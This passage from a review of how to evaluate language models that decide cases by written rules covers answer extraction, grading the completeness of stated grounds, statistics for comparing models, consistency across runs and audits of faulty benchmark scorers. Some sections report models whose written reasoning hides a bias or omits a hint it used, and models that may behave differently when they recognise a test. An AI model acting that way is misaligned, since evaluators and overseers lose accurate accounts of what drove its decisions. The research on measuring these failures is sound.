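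Ranking models by format failures can put them in the wrong order. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest failure rate of the eight models, 18.5%, but the decisions it returned agreed completely with those of Qwen3-32B. Llama-3-8B failed only 0.5% of the time, but it agreed with the larger Llama on just 71% of decisions, and the smaller model probably made most of the mistakes. Chun and Elkins also take the 68.3% failure rate of a model without instruction training as evidence that such training is necessary for following rules. That rate shows that the model struggled with the format, but not whether it could apply a credit score threshold.

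### Finding the decision in free text

Prose replies avoid most format failures, but a program has to find the decision in the text. In the prose experiment by Chun and Elkins, the program found a decision in every reply. It relied on an explicit label in 61.9% of replies, on the first match in 19.5% and on bold text in 14.8%.

The program may still have recorded some decisions wrongly. Suppose a reply reads, "The applicant asks us to approve the loan, but the score is too low, so I deny it." A program that records the first decision word it finds would record APPROVE. Using the last one would give the right result here but the wrong one for "DENY. With a score of 700, I would approve."

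*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses both a program and a small language model to extract answers to multiple-choice questions from replies. The program tries five text patterns in order and then falls back on the last match. If the language model gives an answer, it takes precedence. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that pattern matching substantially lowered the measured scores of many models. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors, so part of their lead over small models in some benchmarks may come from better formatting.

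When only two or three decisions are permitted, it is simpler to require a fixed last line, such as "Final decision: DENY", and score only that line. RGDT-Bench does this, and one of its cases shows why researchers should still save the rest of the response. The model had to decide whether someone could reclaim the tax on a computer bought only for private use. It reasoned correctly that the buyer was not eligible and that the answer should be negative, then wrote "positive" on the last line. Exact match rightly counts this as an error, because an institution would act on the last line, but the rest of the response shows that the model had understood the rule.

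### Rule recall and rule precision

If a response cites rules, a grader can score the citations separately from the decision. In RuleWeaver, Yu and colleagues use two measures:

rule recall = required rules cited / all required rules

rule precision = cited rules applied correctly / all cited rules

Precision is zero if the response cites no rules. A model might approve the loan applicant with a score of 695, a debt ratio of 32.1% and verified income, and give this explanation: "F1: the score of 695 is above 680. F2: the debt ratio of 32.1% is above the 30% minimum." The decision is correct, but approval requires F1, F2 and F3. Rule recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the response omits F3. Rule precision is 1/2, or 50%, because F2 sets a maximum of 40% and no minimum.

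Precision more often means the share of cited rules that are on the required list, which would be 100% here. Precision figures from different benchmarks may therefore not be comparable.

Neither recall nor precision is enough alone, because a model can get perfect recall by citing every rule in the prompt, or perfect precision by citing only the rule it is surest of. Perfect recall is also weak evidence of understanding, since 65.6% of the RuleWeaver answers that cited every required rule misapplied at least one cited rule.

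If an applicant fails both the score and the debt requirement, either failure justifies DENY. A reply that cites only F1 makes a valid argument, but its recall is 50% if the reference lists both rules. Whether the reply deserves full marks depends on the explanation's purpose. F1 is enough to justify the decision, but an applicant who wants to reapply also needs to know about the debt ratio.

### RGDT-Bench and complete grounds

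RGDT-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, takes the more demanding view. It measures *warrant completeness*, which is whether a response states every judgement, rule and piece of evidence that the reference requires for the decision. A response must pass five checks:

| Check | What the response must do | How a correct denial of the mortgage could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgement on the rule that governs it | It calls the score too low without using the threshold in F1 |
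| Condition | Make every required judgement, and make it correctly | It never considers the debt ratio |
| Evidence | Support each judgement with facts from the file | It accepts the reported income without using the W-2 |
| Aggregation | Combine all the judgements as the rules require | It judges all three criteria but explains the denial by the score alone |
| Outcome | Reach the gold answer | It can't fail, because DENY is correct |

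The insurance-style rejection based on a missed deadline passes the outcome check but is incomplete, because it omits the waiver and doesn't address whether the policy covers the claim.

The benchmark has 452 cases from four sources: ConditionalQA, ShARC, the basketball trades in RuleArena, and a collection of contracts. Some cases appear in several versions, with misleading extra passages or longer documents, for a total of 904 prompts. Six open models each answered every prompt 16 times, giving 86,784 responses.

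Grading has two stages. GPT-5.6 Sol first lists the claims in the model's reasoning, without seeing the reference or the final decision. A program then compares these claims and the decision with the reference. This gave the following results:

| Model | Correct decisions | Complete grounds | Correct decisions with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
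| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
| Average | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% |

The last column is a share of correct decisions only, and it weights each kind of task equally, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns. Without the two DeepSeek models, the 40.2% average would be 29%. None of the six models is a leading commercial model, so the share for the best current models could be quite different.

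The most common problem was that models gave a judgement without stating the rule that governs it. Longer documents lowered completeness by an average of 6.7 percentage points on the tasks that had them. Misleading extra passages had little effect.

Three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 87% of them. Agreement ranged from 79% on basketball trades to 98% on contracts. As in the RuleWeaver audit, the reviewers worked from the reference, so their agreement does not show that the reference is right.

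It also matters which text the benchmark grades. The models had to reason in a separate channel and return only a label as the final answer, so their reasoning is closer to working notes than to an explanation for an applicant. When Zhao and colleagues told the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds fell by only about two points. Models might do better if they had to write a decision letter after reasoning, but the study did not test this.

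### The objection from short arguments

A response can be incomplete and still prove its conclusion. For example, "The score is 672, F1 requires more than 680, so DENY" is a sound argument whatever the debt ratio is.

In Zhao and colleagues' own example, a contract case has three conditions, and the answer is negative if the contract contradicts any of them. The model judged all three correctly and explained its negative answer by citing the one contradicted condition. The benchmark marked the response incomplete because the explanation left out the other two.

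They reply that they meant completeness to require more than a sufficient proof. When they recalculated the results without the aggregation check, which this response had failed, the share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds fell only from 40.2% to 35.7%.

That answers only part of the objection. A model that stops at the first decisive condition never judges the others, so it would still fail the condition check. Such responses seem fairly uncommon, however, as only 391 of the 4,187 correct but incomplete responses left out a required judgement altogether. Some of the other failures could still be harmless, such as remarking in passing that the debt ratio is fine without mentioning F2. A benchmark could settle the matter by reporting separately how many responses give a sufficient argument and how many cover everything.

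### Program checks and model graders

A program can reliably check that a cited rule exists, that a quoted figure is in the file, and that the rule leads to the stated decision. For rule F1 and a score of 672, the last check only requires comparing the score with the threshold of 680. The program always gives the same result, but it needs the reply in a predictable form. A search for "F1" or "680" would miss "well short of our minimum score", while a language model would easily recognise that phrase as a reference to the threshold. RGDT-Bench uses both methods. A model extracts the claims and a program checks them, but if the model misses or invents a claim, the program will be checking an incomplete or false set of claims.

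Many benchmarks use a model to do all the scoring. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators, of which fifteen were language models with written grading instructions and three were models trained to score responses. None had access to the reference. The main measure was *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen complete response higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 50%.

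The best evaluator on a mixture of right and wrong decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 70.54%. When every decision was correct, the best score was only 57.26%, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Much of the evaluators' success on the mixture evidently came from noticing wrong decisions. Their ranking probably means little, because the scores are close and the test has only 90 underlying cases.

In one case, a benefit depends on whether a soldier received treatment and was likely to be discharged for a disability. The file records that the soldier lost a leg but contains nothing about treatment or discharge. A model correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient, but its reasoning included the unsupported guess "He lost a leg, likely discharged." Qwen3.5-27B assigned a 98% probability that this reasoning was complete.

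Some graders may have scored low because they judged completeness differently from the reference. On the ShARC cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.76% and Gemini-3.8-Flash 39.21%, so they tended to prefer the responses labelled incomplete. That could be chance, or they may have credited short arguments that count as incomplete under the reference. Graders that can see the reference might score considerably higher.

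A weak grader also hides differences between models. Suppose it passes a share *t* of complete responses and wrongly passes a share *f* of incomplete ones. If a model's true rate of completeness is *p*, the grader will report

*f* + *p*(*t* − *f*).

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by *t* − *f*, as long as the grader has the same error rates on both. This factor is *Youden's J*, and balanced accuracy equals (1 + *J*) / 2. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by balanced accuracy for this reason.

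Among responses with correct decisions, Llama-3.1-70B passed 98.39% of the complete ones but caught only 10.45% of the incomplete ones. Its ordinary accuracy would be about 68%, because most of the responses were complete. But its *J* is only 0.088, so a true difference of 20 points between two models would appear as less than 2 points.

Training a grader to judge completeness helps. Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their completeness labels, and it reached an AUROC of 69.24% on correct decisions, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained only on whether decisions were right. The specialised grader still detected only a third of the incomplete responses. It may also have learned some quirks of the automatic labels, though it scored nearly as well, at 66.84%, against human labels.

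### Whether the cited rule caused the decision

Even a complete and correct explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. The paper warns that a model could produce plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias from its training data. A model might deny the mortgage because of the applicant's name but cite F1, which happens to justify the same decision.

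The reply format can make this more likely. Chun and Elkins's template puts the decision before the lists of facts and rules. Language models write from left to right, so unless the model reasons before it replies, it has already written DENY when it cites F1.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether models that follow the hint mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several results. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of the cases where they used it. A 2026 evaluation of 12 open models by Young found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%, which depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. Another study found that training with rewards only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while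 accuracy held steady. Training a model on gold answers alone could therefore make its explanations less trustworthy.

A planted hint is somewhat artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning without one. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and argue for each answer. The paper also found reasoning that left out important parts of the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites similar evidence that reasoning can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

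This affects how we should read the field in the mortgage reply that lists ignored facts. In Chun and Elkins's experiment, 53.9% of replies to the emotional prompts listed terms such as "hardship" or "distress" as ignored, compared with 4.8% of replies to the neutral ones. DeepSeek R1 explicitly rejected the story in all of its reasoning. These statements show that the models recognised the story as inadmissible, but the evidence that it had little influence on their decisions is the near-zero decision drift.

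To learn what caused a decision, researchers have to change something, such as the model's written reasoning, and see whether the decision changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer follows them. If a model reads "672 is above 680" in its own notes and still denies the loan, that written step did not determine the decision. The paper reports that how much the reasoning influences the answer depends on how difficult the task is. A model may not need the notes for a task as easy as checking a single threshold.

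The other option is to alter the case. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test that changes whichever fact the model cited as decisive. If the model cited the score of 672 for a denial, the test would raise the score to 700. This is the same as the evidence-changed control, except that the model's explanation determines which fact to change. If the decision is still DENY, the score was not the whole reason.

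Passing this test shows that the score affects the decision, but other factors, such as a bias against one group, may affect it too. Such a bias would not show at a score of 672, where the rules deny everyone. Researchers would have to vary the group while keeping the score at 700 to find the bias, which the explanations may never mention.

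## Comparing models with repeated runs and few scenarios

Suppose a model decides each of Chun and Elkins's nine scenarios 20 times. It is right every time on seven of them and wrong every time on the other two, so its accuracy is 140 out of 180, or 77.8%. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is about 3 points if we treat the 180 replies as independent and about 15 points if we treat the nine scenarios as the units. We need the 15-point figure to judge how well the score predicts accuracy on new cases, because the 19 repeat runs of each scenario gave the same result as the first and so added no information.

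### What each standard error measures

If we treat the 180 replies as independent, the standard error is √(0.778 × 0.222 / 180), or 3.1 points. If we treat the nine scenarios as the sample instead, we use the model's accuracy on each one, which is 100% on seven and 0% on two. These accuracies have a standard deviation of 44 points, so the standard error is 44 / √9, or 14.7 points.

| Question | Standard error |
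|---|---|
| What would the model score if it decided the same nine scenarios again? | 0, because its decisions never vary |
| What would it score on nine other scenarios of the same kind? | About 15 points |
| How precise would the score be if the 180 replies came from 180 different scenarios? | About 3 points |

The 3-point figure would also suit a model with the same accuracy that is right 77.8% of the time on every scenario. Each run of that model gives an independent result, so 20 runs provide much more information than one.

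Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both models. If a model answers *n* scenarios *K* times each, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is

(*V* + *S* / *K*) / *n*,

where *V* is the variance of its success rate between scenarios and *S* is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs shrink only *S* / *K*. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two runs per scenario then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

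With so few scenarios, even the right standard error can produce a strange interval. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model that gets seven of the nine scenarios right, it runs from 49% to 107%, and for one that gets all nine right, it has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. The Wilson interval is 45% to 94% for seven out of nine and 70% to 100% for nine out of nine. So a model with a perfect score on this benchmark could still get more than a quarter of such cases wrong.

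### Scenarios that share their rules

The nine scenarios are not fully independent either, since they use only three sets of rules. A model that misreads a grade-appeal rule may fail several appeals for the same reason. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for this by adding a term for every pair of scenarios in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1 / *n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

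where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different scenarios with the same rules, *s̄* is the overall score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If both of the model's failures are grade appeals, the standard error rises from 14.7 to 18.8 points. On a real reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled it.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a test score varies when the problems come from few sources. The test used school maths problems made from templates, with different names and numbers in each variant. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10.

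A standard formula, the *design effect*, gives the approximate loss. If each source supplies *v* scenarios whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*v* − 1)ρ.

For the maths templates, ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates were worth roughly 13 independent ones. For coding tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04. The formula also applies to repeated runs. If a model reaches the same decision on a scenario in every run, ρ is 1, so 20 runs of nine scenarios are worth 180 / 20 = 9 independent replies.

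This matters for benchmarks that generate their cases with a program. Ten thousand loan files under one policy can measure very precisely how well a model applies that policy, but they are weak evidence of how well it handles triage. For scenarios under the same rules, ρ probably depends on how the model fails. It would be high if the model misreads a rule and low if it occasionally slips in arithmetic.

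Three sets of rules are also too few to estimate clustering from a benchmark's own results. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Estimating ρ from separate data, such as other templates or earlier models' results, raised these figures to between 93% and 98%.

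### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same scenarios hard. Miller's method uses this to make the comparison more precise:

1. For each scenario, average each model's results over its runs.
2. Subtract one model's average from the other's.
3. Take the mean of these differences, which is the gap between the models.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √*n* to get the standard error of the gap.

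Suppose a second model fails only one of the two scenarios that the first model failed. The gap between their scores is 11.1 points. Its standard error is 18.4 points if we treat the two scores as unrelated and 11.1 if we pair them by scenario. Even with pairing, the gap is no larger than its standard error, because it comes from a single scenario.

For results that are either right or wrong, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where exactly one model is right. The exact version of the test calculates how often tossing a coin for each of these scenarios would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With nine scenarios and models that give the same answers on every run, the smallest gap that passes the usual 5% threshold is six wins to none, or 67 percentage points. Extra runs would not reduce this minimum.

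Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. Eight models form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, we would expect one or two "significant" differences by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) compares every pair and corrects for this with a method such as Holm's, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values.

### How many scenarios a 5-point gap requires

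Miller's formula for the number of scenarios, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ, comes to

*n* = 7.85 × (*W* + *S*₁ / *K* + *S*₂ / *K*) / δ².

*W* is the variance between scenarios of the difference in the two models' success rates, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are their variances between runs. Suppose each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Then *S*₁ and *S*₂ are 1/6 and *W* is 1/12. (Miller's paper gives *W* as 1/9 under the same assumptions, which seems to be a slip. Its estimate of 969 questions for a 3-point gap should be 727.) For a gap of 5 points:

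| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| 2 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 5 | 471 | 2,355 |
| 20 | 314 | 6,280 |
| No limit | 262 | No limit |

Running each scenario once is the cheapest design if a program generates the scenarios. If two lawyers have to read every case, it may cost less to use fewer scenarios and run each one several times, but the comparison still requires at least 262 scenarios.

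Even spreading is a poor assumption for simple rules, where a strong model is nearly always right on most scenarios. If neither model varies between runs, the number depends on *r*, the share of scenarios where exactly one of them is right:

*n* = 7.85 × (*r* − δ²) / δ².

Detecting a 5-point gap then requires about 310 scenarios if *r* is 10% and 620 if it is 20%. Clustering increases the number needed, for example from 310 to about 580 with ten scenarios per set of rules and a ρ of 0.1 for the differences.

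*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) supports repeated runs more strongly. It compared many pairs of models on maths and coding tests and found that variation between runs usually mattered more than the choice of questions. With single, unpaired runs on a coding test of 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be told apart. Pairing their results question by question lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowered it to 2 to 4. Repeated runs are worthwhile when a model's answers change from run to run. Answers rarely changed on the simple threshold checks in the mortgage study, so extra scenarios should help more there.

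Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation. A model that denies the mortgage in 60% of runs at its normal setting might deny it every time at 0, so the test would miss the wrongful approvals the model makes in normal use. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation persisted at temperature 0. One agent's average score also fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at 0.

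### Getting the same case right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model would decide the same case correctly twice. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this called *pass^k*, the chance that *k* runs of a scenario are all correct, averaged over the scenarios. If a model is right in *c* of *m* runs of a scenario, the estimate for that scenario is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For 18 correct runs out of 20 and *k* = 5, this is 8,568 / 15,504, or 55%. Simply raising the observed 90% to the fifth power gives 59%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

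Two models can both be right 90% of the time and have very different values of pass^k:

| *k* | Right 90% of the time on every scenario | Always right on 90% of scenarios, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |

This matters to institutions that must treat like cases alike. If two homeowners submit identical files to the inconsistent model, there is an 18% chance that it approves one and denies the other, and nothing in the rules would explain the difference. Inconsistency also favors applicants who reapply. An applicant who should be denied, but whom the model approves one time in ten, has a 41% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

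The steady model treats identical files identically, but it denies some qualified people every time. This is also unfair, though an auditor could find and correct these repeated mistakes more easily than inconsistent ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. For a success rate of *p* on a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90%. A model that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, so an institution needs to see accuracy as well. In the paper's tests of 15 models on customer service and general assistant tasks, consistency stayed low even for recent models.

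The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved the task with full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus also solved more tasks at least once (47 to 36), but Astra solved more tasks in all five runs (15 to 9). A programmer who can test several attempts might prefer Opus, but a lender who acts on the first decision should probably compare models by the tasks they solve every time.

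Other long tasks show a similar gap. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Kimi-K3 solved 88% of tasks at least once in three runs and 59% all three times. Short decisions by explicit rules can be much more consistent. On *StreamDecisionBench*, GPT-6 Astra made two mistakes in three passes, each at a different moment, so it was right every time at 478 of 480 moments, a pass^3 of 99.6%.

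### Changes of wording and order

A benchmark can vary how it presents the same policy by rewording the rules, shuffling their order, listing DENY before APPROVE, or changing the layout of the applicant's figures. Every variant must keep the same gold answer, so someone has to check that the rewording hasn't changed "above 680" to "at least 680".

All models should receive the same variants so that the comparison stays paired. Ten wordings of one scenario still count as one scenario when we calculate the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of individual paraphrases.

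Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five paraphrases of every task. The models handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied considerably. Robustness to paraphrasing was scored as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. This score can hide changes, because a model that newly fails some tasks but newly passes just as many still scores 1. As with decision drift, it helps to report how many individual decisions change.

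The order of the permitted decisions may matter less for current language models. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in three small classification sets, and gemma4-31b changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items, but Laya, a specialised decision model, changed 31.7% of its answers on one set. The order of cases can also matter when one prompt contains several. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was larger than the variation from choosing different items. A benchmark should therefore use one application per prompt, unless the office plans to process applications in batches.

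Whether to report the mean or the worst case depends on who controls the wording. A lender that will use one fixed prompt should test that prompt. For a general benchmark, the mean over several wordings is a fair estimate of what a typical user would get. If the wording will vary from case to case, the most useful figure is the share of scenarios the model gets right under every wording.

The score on the worst prompt is harder to interpret, because it falls as researchers try more prompts, even when wording has no effect. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 scenarios right, whatever the wording, the lowest score from ten prompts will average about 85%. Rerunning the worst prompt would show whether it is really worse.

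### When strong models score near 100%

A benchmark is *saturated* when every strong model scores near 100%. It can no longer rank those models, but their scores still give an upper bound on their error rates. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent scenarios, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For a lender with 10,000 similar applications, that could still mean up to about 100 errors.

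*StreamDecisionBench* shows how much a ranking can change when a saturated task gets harder. It tested GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT models, Luna and Terra, along with the fast decision model Jev. The right-hand column is the average share of time with a correct decision in use, over a range of speeds:

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy without time pressure | Score with time pressure |
|---|---|---|
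| Astra, low | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra, low | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Luna, low | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Terra, none | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Luna, none | 43.5% | 30.9% |

Astra drops from first to fourth, and Jev rises from fifth to first. Jev leads Terra by 3 points, but the standard error of that lead depends on the unit we use. Based on the variation between the three passes, it is about 1 point. If we treat the benchmark's four kinds of application as the units, it is about 5 points, because Jev was ahead in three of them and 11 points behind in the fourth. Jev's lead on these scenarios is fairly secure, but it might not hold for a new application.

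Irrelevant facts can also reverse a ranking. In the bankruptcy cases described earlier, o3 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 before these facts were added and far behind afterward. In the 2026 results, models handled exceptions worse than other complications, and longer documents made their stated grounds less complete. These results are averages over several models, so they don't show whether exceptions or long documents changed the ranking.

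To make the mortgage scenario harder, a designer could add an exception for applicants with a long payment record, an irrelevant rule about commercial loans, or a long lending manual that contains the four relevant rules. The designer should add these one at a time and report a score for each, since a model that handles exceptions may still fail to find the relevant rules in a long manual. A harder test also needs as many scenarios as an easy one because, as Wang points out, difficulty does not compensate for a small sample once models solve some of the problems.

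### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently than it does in use, and adding scenarios would not correct for that. The mortgage prompt would be easy to recognise. It has a rubric, a tidy list of figures and a hardship story in a block labelled as not to be used, whereas a real file might have scanned letters and missing pages. Generating new cases doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test's style without having seen its answers.

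There is little direct evidence of how much this affects decisions by written rules. The effect may be small when a case depends on a single comparison, since a model that can compare 672 with 680 has no obvious reason to do it only in tests. Simulated workplaces seem more vulnerable, because an agent that suspects a test might read out a disclosure that it would otherwise skip.

Researchers can test for an effect with matched prompts. One version of the mortgage prompt would describe the file as a test case, and the other as a live application whose result goes straight to the homeowner. The gold answer is DENY in both, so if decisions differ more often than they do between two runs of the same prompt, the description influenced them. If they don't, the result is reassuring only if the model treated the description as true. Some models write in their reasoning that a case looks like a test,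 which helps researchers check this, but a model may also detect a test without writing that it has.

A lender that already uses a model can do better by having two people independently decide a random sample of its real applications and comparing their answers with the model's. If the model makes many more errors on these applications than on the benchmark, one possible cause is that it recognizes the benchmark. Another is that the real files are messier. The lender could separate the two by putting the benchmark's cases into the same messy format.

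## Audits of published benchmarks

When a model's decision differs from the gold answer, the gold answer may be wrong. Xiao and Cai looked for wrong gold answers in nine public benchmarks: RuleArena, OpenExempt, DeonticBench, ShARC, ConditionalQA, LegalBench's version of the SARA tax cases, PolicyGuardBench, and two simulated workplaces, WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany. They also checked the scorers, the programs that grade the responses. To measure the effect of some faults, they corrected a gold answer or a scorer and then graded saved responses again, which is called *rescoring*.

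### What each finding had to show

A gold answer may be correct even if it looks wrong. In one ConditionalQA case, someone asks whether they can request permission to appeal to a higher tribunal. The gold answer is an unconditional yes, although the policy sets deadlines and procedures. Xiao and Cai kept this answer because the question is about requesting permission, not getting it.

They required four things of every finding:

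- the faulty component, such as a gold answer or a scorer, and its exact version
- a complete example that shows the fault
- a control, or a trace through the source, that links the fault to its cause
- the consequence for the evaluation

Suppose a benchmark's answer file listed APPROVE for the homeowner with a credit score of 672, when the correct answer is DENY. An audit report would identify the file and its version, and show rule F1 beside the application. The control could be an applicant with a score of 700, for whom APPROVE is correct. Because of the error, the benchmark would mark models wrong for answering DENY.

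Xiao and Cai replaced a gold answer only if the policy and the case supported the new one. In another ConditionalQA case, the question is whether a company may make people redundant without a consultation. The gold answer is "yes", although the policy includes the instruction to "always consult". The company did not hold a full consultation, but a partial one might be enough, so Xiao and Cai rejected "yes" without replacing it with "no".

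### Wrong answers and wrong programs

The RuleArena fault is a missing step in a tax calculation. The tax form instructs people to subtract their credits from their tax and enter zero if the result is negative. With tax *t*, credits *c*, other taxes *o* and payments *p*, the final amount is

max(0, *t* − *c*) + *o* − *p*,

where a negative total means a refund. RuleArena's program used *t* − *c* without the zero. In one case, the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the difference is −$1,090. Other taxes exceed payments by $703. The taxpayer therefore owes $703, but the stored answer was a refund of $387. The model Haiku 5.5 answered $703, and the scorer rejected it.

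Restoring the zero changes 27 of the 300 gold answers. Haiku's lead over Gemma 4 31B then falls from 14 cases to 4, while GPT6 Luna stays first. A lead of 14 cases could be significant on McNemar's test if there were about 40 or fewer cases that exactly one of the two models got right, but a lead of 4 never could be.

Of the 61 responses that gained credit, 48 explicitly applied the rule about zero, so most of the gain came from models that had followed the form. A response can still match the corrected answer despite a mistake in its calculation. Gemma once added up five credits as $8,841 instead of $7,841, but both totals exceed the tax, so the answer was zero either way.

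One program in DeonticBench reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out. The law gives a taxpayer a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for each dependent, so Alice, who supports her father, Bob, should get $4,000. The program counts Bob's exemption twice, because it finds two proofs that he is a dependent, and leaves out Alice's own. The total is still $4,000, so the tax is correct. When Xiao and Cai removed one of the two proofs, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose by $620.

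An audit found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 DeonticBench programs it screened, although the scorer accepted the output of all 618. These faults don't affect a model that only has to match the stored answers. They matter more when someone trains a model on the programs, as Dou and colleagues did, because the model may learn errors such as counting the same person twice.

### Scorers that misread or skip replies

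The flaw with the largest effect was in the scorer for LegalBench's tax task, in which models calculate how much someone owes. The scorer should accept answers within about 10% of the gold answer, but it deletes any decimal point before reading the number. If the gold answer is $259,487, a reply of $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713 and fails. A reply of $2,594.87 becomes 259,487 and passes, even though it is a hundredth of the right amount.

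The scorer also has trouble with zero. It accepts a reply *y* to a gold answer *r* if

|*y* / (*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1.

When the correct tax *r* is zero, the answer *y* has to be between 0.09 and 0.11, but the scorer reads only whole numbers. No reply can therefore get credit in the four cases where nobody owes tax, and the gold answers themselves score 92 out of 96.

ConditionalQA's scorer wrongly leaves unanswered questions out of the average. A file with 284 perfect replies scores 100% if the 285th is missing, but 99.6% if it is wrong. In Xiao and Cai's test, which required JSON, Luna had no usable reply to 24 of the 285 questions and Gemma had none to 53. Counting these as zero lowers both scores.

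The table shows the scores before and after each repair, with the models' responses unchanged:

| Model | RuleArena tax, out of 300 | LegalBench tax, out of 96 | ConditionalQA, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 | 58.6% → 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 | 52.3% → 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 | 58.0% → 47.2% |

On LegalBench, the repair moves Luna from first to last, but neither order means much because the models are at most one case apart before it and four cases apart after it. More importantly, the scorer reported accuracy of about 9% for models that were right about 90% of the time. On ConditionalQA, Gemma seemed level with Haiku only because the scorer ignored Gemma's missing replies. The fault does not affect complete files, including eight from an earlier study that Xiao and Cai rescored, so it does not show that published ConditionalQA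 scores are wrong.

Scorers in simulated workplaces can also fail to check part of the task. In one TheAgentCompany task, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether it fits a $10,000 budget. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the expected totals but the wrong answer about the budget every time, and the scorer gave these replies full marks. A WorkArena++ task allows at most one hour between scheduled requests, but its scorer accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. No agent produced these replies or schedules, so it is unclear how often the faults inflate a real agent's score.

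### Conflicting labels and faulty steps

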